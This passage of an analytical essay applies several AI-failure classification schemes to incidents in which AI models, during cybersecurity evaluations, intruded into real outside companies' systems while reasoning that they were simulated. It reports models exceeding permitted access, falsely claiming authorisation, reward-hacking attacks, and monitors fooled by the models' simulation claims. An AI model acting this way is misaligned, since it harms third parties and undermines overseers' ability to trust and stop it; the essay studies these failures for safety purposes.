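| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It tried to end an impossible task, could not, and entered outsiders' systems | Set up for the exercise |

Anthropic's own classification changed within two months. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July before the company found the fourth case, described the first three as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It treated the models' written statements that they were in a simulation largely as evidence of what they believed. In September, Anthropic said it should have been more cautious about this. It now identified two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue,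 and recklessness, in which it pursues the task even when this could do harm.

These are psychological terms, but Anthropic tied the first one to a measurement. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly made that judgment in about 1% of its steps. Part of this gap would be reasonable even for an unbiased reader, because the copies, unlike Mythos 5 in the incident, had not been falsely told that there was no internet access.

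Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers restarted Mythos 5 from the point where it chose its plan and added signs that the target was real. The share of attempts in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Its written belief about the simulation therefore does not explain its behaviour well.

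The researchers made other changes to the records and let the models continue from there:

| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the task's limits, just before the next step | It stopped in 90% of attempts, compared with none without the reminder |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three steps earlier | It stopped in 40% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the target was on the public internet | It always gave up its original route, but in 22% of attempts looked for a simulated one |
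| Research model | Permission to end a broken test, with a command for doing so | It always left the task soon after its target disappeared |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | It still acted on the company's system in 67% of attempts, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | The share fell to 23%, mostly attempts that only read information |

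The incidents look alike from the outside, but different changes stopped them. Opus 4.7 already described the company as real, so more evidence that it was real made no difference, but evidence about permission did. Having a way out mattered for the research model. These experiments are limited because each one starts partway through a run, and the model may simply continue what it was already doing. They are still better evidence about origins than the models' own explanations.

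### The incidents under each scheme

Most of the labels below are inferences from Anthropic's account, and another reader could reasonably choose differently.

| Scheme | What it needs to know | Class | Repair that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human names (Watson and Hessami) | Behaviour and written reasoning | Probably an epistemic dysfunction | Unclear without a cause |
| Specification, robustness and assurance | What the designers intended, and who could intervene | All three | State the limits, train for impossible tasks, watch the runs |
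| Four areas of risk (Shah and colleagues) | What information the system had | Misalignment for Mythos 5, uncertain for Opus 4.7 | Better training and monitoring, or ordinary safety engineering |
| Reward exploitation | The rewards in training | Possible but unproved | Fix training tasks that reward cheating |
| Changed conditions | What stayed constant in training | Distribution shift, perhaps goal misgeneralization | Vary that property in training |
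| Next-word training | What was common in the training text | A possible contributing cause | Give the model the current date |
| Security lists | Whether anybody attacked the system, and the effect | Unintended failure by cause, security failure by effect | Isolate and test the environment |
| Consistency of errors | Many attempts at the same task | Mostly consistent for Mythos 5 | Change the model or the set-up, since averaging would not help |
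| Internal mechanism | Internal activity, and what happens when it changes | None yet | None yet |
| Ashury-Tahan and colleagues | The text of the run | Incorrect identification | Test whether models identify targets correctly |
| Wu | The full chain of causes | Design-assumption mismatch | Repair the amplifier and concealer as well as the trigger |
| Pittaras and McGregor | Public reports | Unsafe access, with generalization failure as a further cause | Compare similar incidents |

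In much of Claude's training, the websites and applications are simulated, so a model that treats them as simulated is right. Anthropic suggests that this may have made its models too ready to reach the same conclusion elsewhere. The change in conditions resembles the one in CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level during training. Nobody has tested Anthropic's suggestion by training one copy of a model with simulated systems and another with real ones, so it remains a hypothesis.

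The evidence about rewards is also indirect. Anthropic found mild forms of biased reasoning in roughly 2% to 3% of training episodes. If rewards directly encouraged this reasoning, one would expect the rate to rise during training, but it did not. However, a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that the researchers had trained to exploit rewards carried out a simulated attack on Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models did. This shows that reward exploitation can lead to such behaviour, but not that it did so in these incidents.

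Next-word training may have contributed to one small part of the Mythos 5 case. The model treated the year 2026 on the systems it reached as a sign that somebody had staged them. A model whose training text mostly predates 2026 might well assign that year a low probability. Correcting the date alone would probably not have stopped the run, because other signs that the systems were real did little to change the model's actions.

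Anthropic's later simulations give usable numbers for the consistency row. In 150 runs of a similar test, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5. If each run is classed as either harmful or not, the error-incoherence is 0.18 for Mythos 5 and 0.69 for Opus 5, mainly because the newer model makes fewer errors. The rates of harmful action may be higher than in ordinary use, because the program that ran the tests tried to bring out bad behaviour.

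Evidence from models' internal activity does not yet support a class of failure. A tool that describes this activity in words found signs of "this is real" in 44 of 234 steps where Mythos 5's written reasoning referred to a simulation. But such tools can produce made-up explanations, and these analyses did not test the effect of changing the activity.

### Where the classes conflict

Shah and colleagues' distinction between misalignment and mistakes gives no stable answer for Opus 4.7's attack, because the label depends on how far the researchers question the model. Nobody had told the model that the company was outside the exercise, so the harm looks like a mistake caused by missing information. When the researchers asked whether it had authorisation, it answered yes in 75% of attempts. When they then asked who had given it and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded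 every time that its actions were not permitted. This points towards misalignment, since the model could have reached that conclusion from the information it already had.

Under the US agencies' definition, a control incident requires significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits set by the operator. Anthropic had instructed the models to break into a fictional target and had not told them which systems were off limits. The incidents qualify if the intended isolation counts as a limit, but may not if only limits in the instructions count, even though the damage to the outside companies is the same under either reading.

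The three older classes are largely compatible, because each describes a different part of what went wrong. Choosing only one would leave out useful repairs for the other two parts. The missing limits were a fault in the specification. The models handled impossible tasks and misleading conditions badly, which is a robustness problem. Assurance also failed, because nobody was watching closely enough to stop the runs and a fault in Anthropic's own test software prevented Opus 4.6 from ending its task.

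Wu's layers fit these incidents better than a single class does. The open connection was the trigger. Impossible tasks, unclear limits and the models' tendency to carry on with what they had started helped turn it into an intrusion. Weak monitoring concealed the result until Anthropic searched its records.

The layers also show that a repair for one incident may not work for another. Anthropic tested a monitoring program that reads a model's reasoning and actions after a run. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the statements about a simulation led it to classify the activity as harmless. Removing the reasoning raised this to about 50%. The same change failed for the research model. The monitor flagged nothing when it saw only the actions, because it depended on the reasoning, in which the model had acknowledged the harm.

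### Human purposes and set-up

*Not the Machine's Fault* (2025), a paper in *AI & Society*, argues that failures of this sort come from what people use computers for and how they set them up. An article on AIhub argues that calling a system "autonomous" draws attention away from people's choices of objectives, permissions and deployment.

Much of the record supports this view. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, left the connection open. People also wrote the instructions, asked for an attack, and switched off the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

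However, the open connection alone does not explain the models' behaviour. In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model still took unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In the later simulations, Mythos 5 acted harmfully more than twice as often as Opus 5 in the same kind of test, so the difference has to come from the models.

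Defenders of the human view can reply that people made the models too. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with some early training tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that it could not finish, and one without them. It released the version without them, which staff found much more usable and which had only slightly worse safety scores. The company now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. In a later comparison, a copy trained with a broader set of such tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, while the released model averaged 4.1.

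This reply is sound, but it makes the class very broad. If human purposes and set-up include every decision about training, nearly every AI failure belongs in the class, including the lava world and the wrong birthday. The class is useful for deciding who is responsible, and it discourages people from blaming a machine for an instruction they forgot to write. It does not help an engineer decide whether to close a network connection or change the training tasks. In this case Anthropic had reason to do both, because closing the connection would not have made Mythos 5 any more likely to stop on its own.
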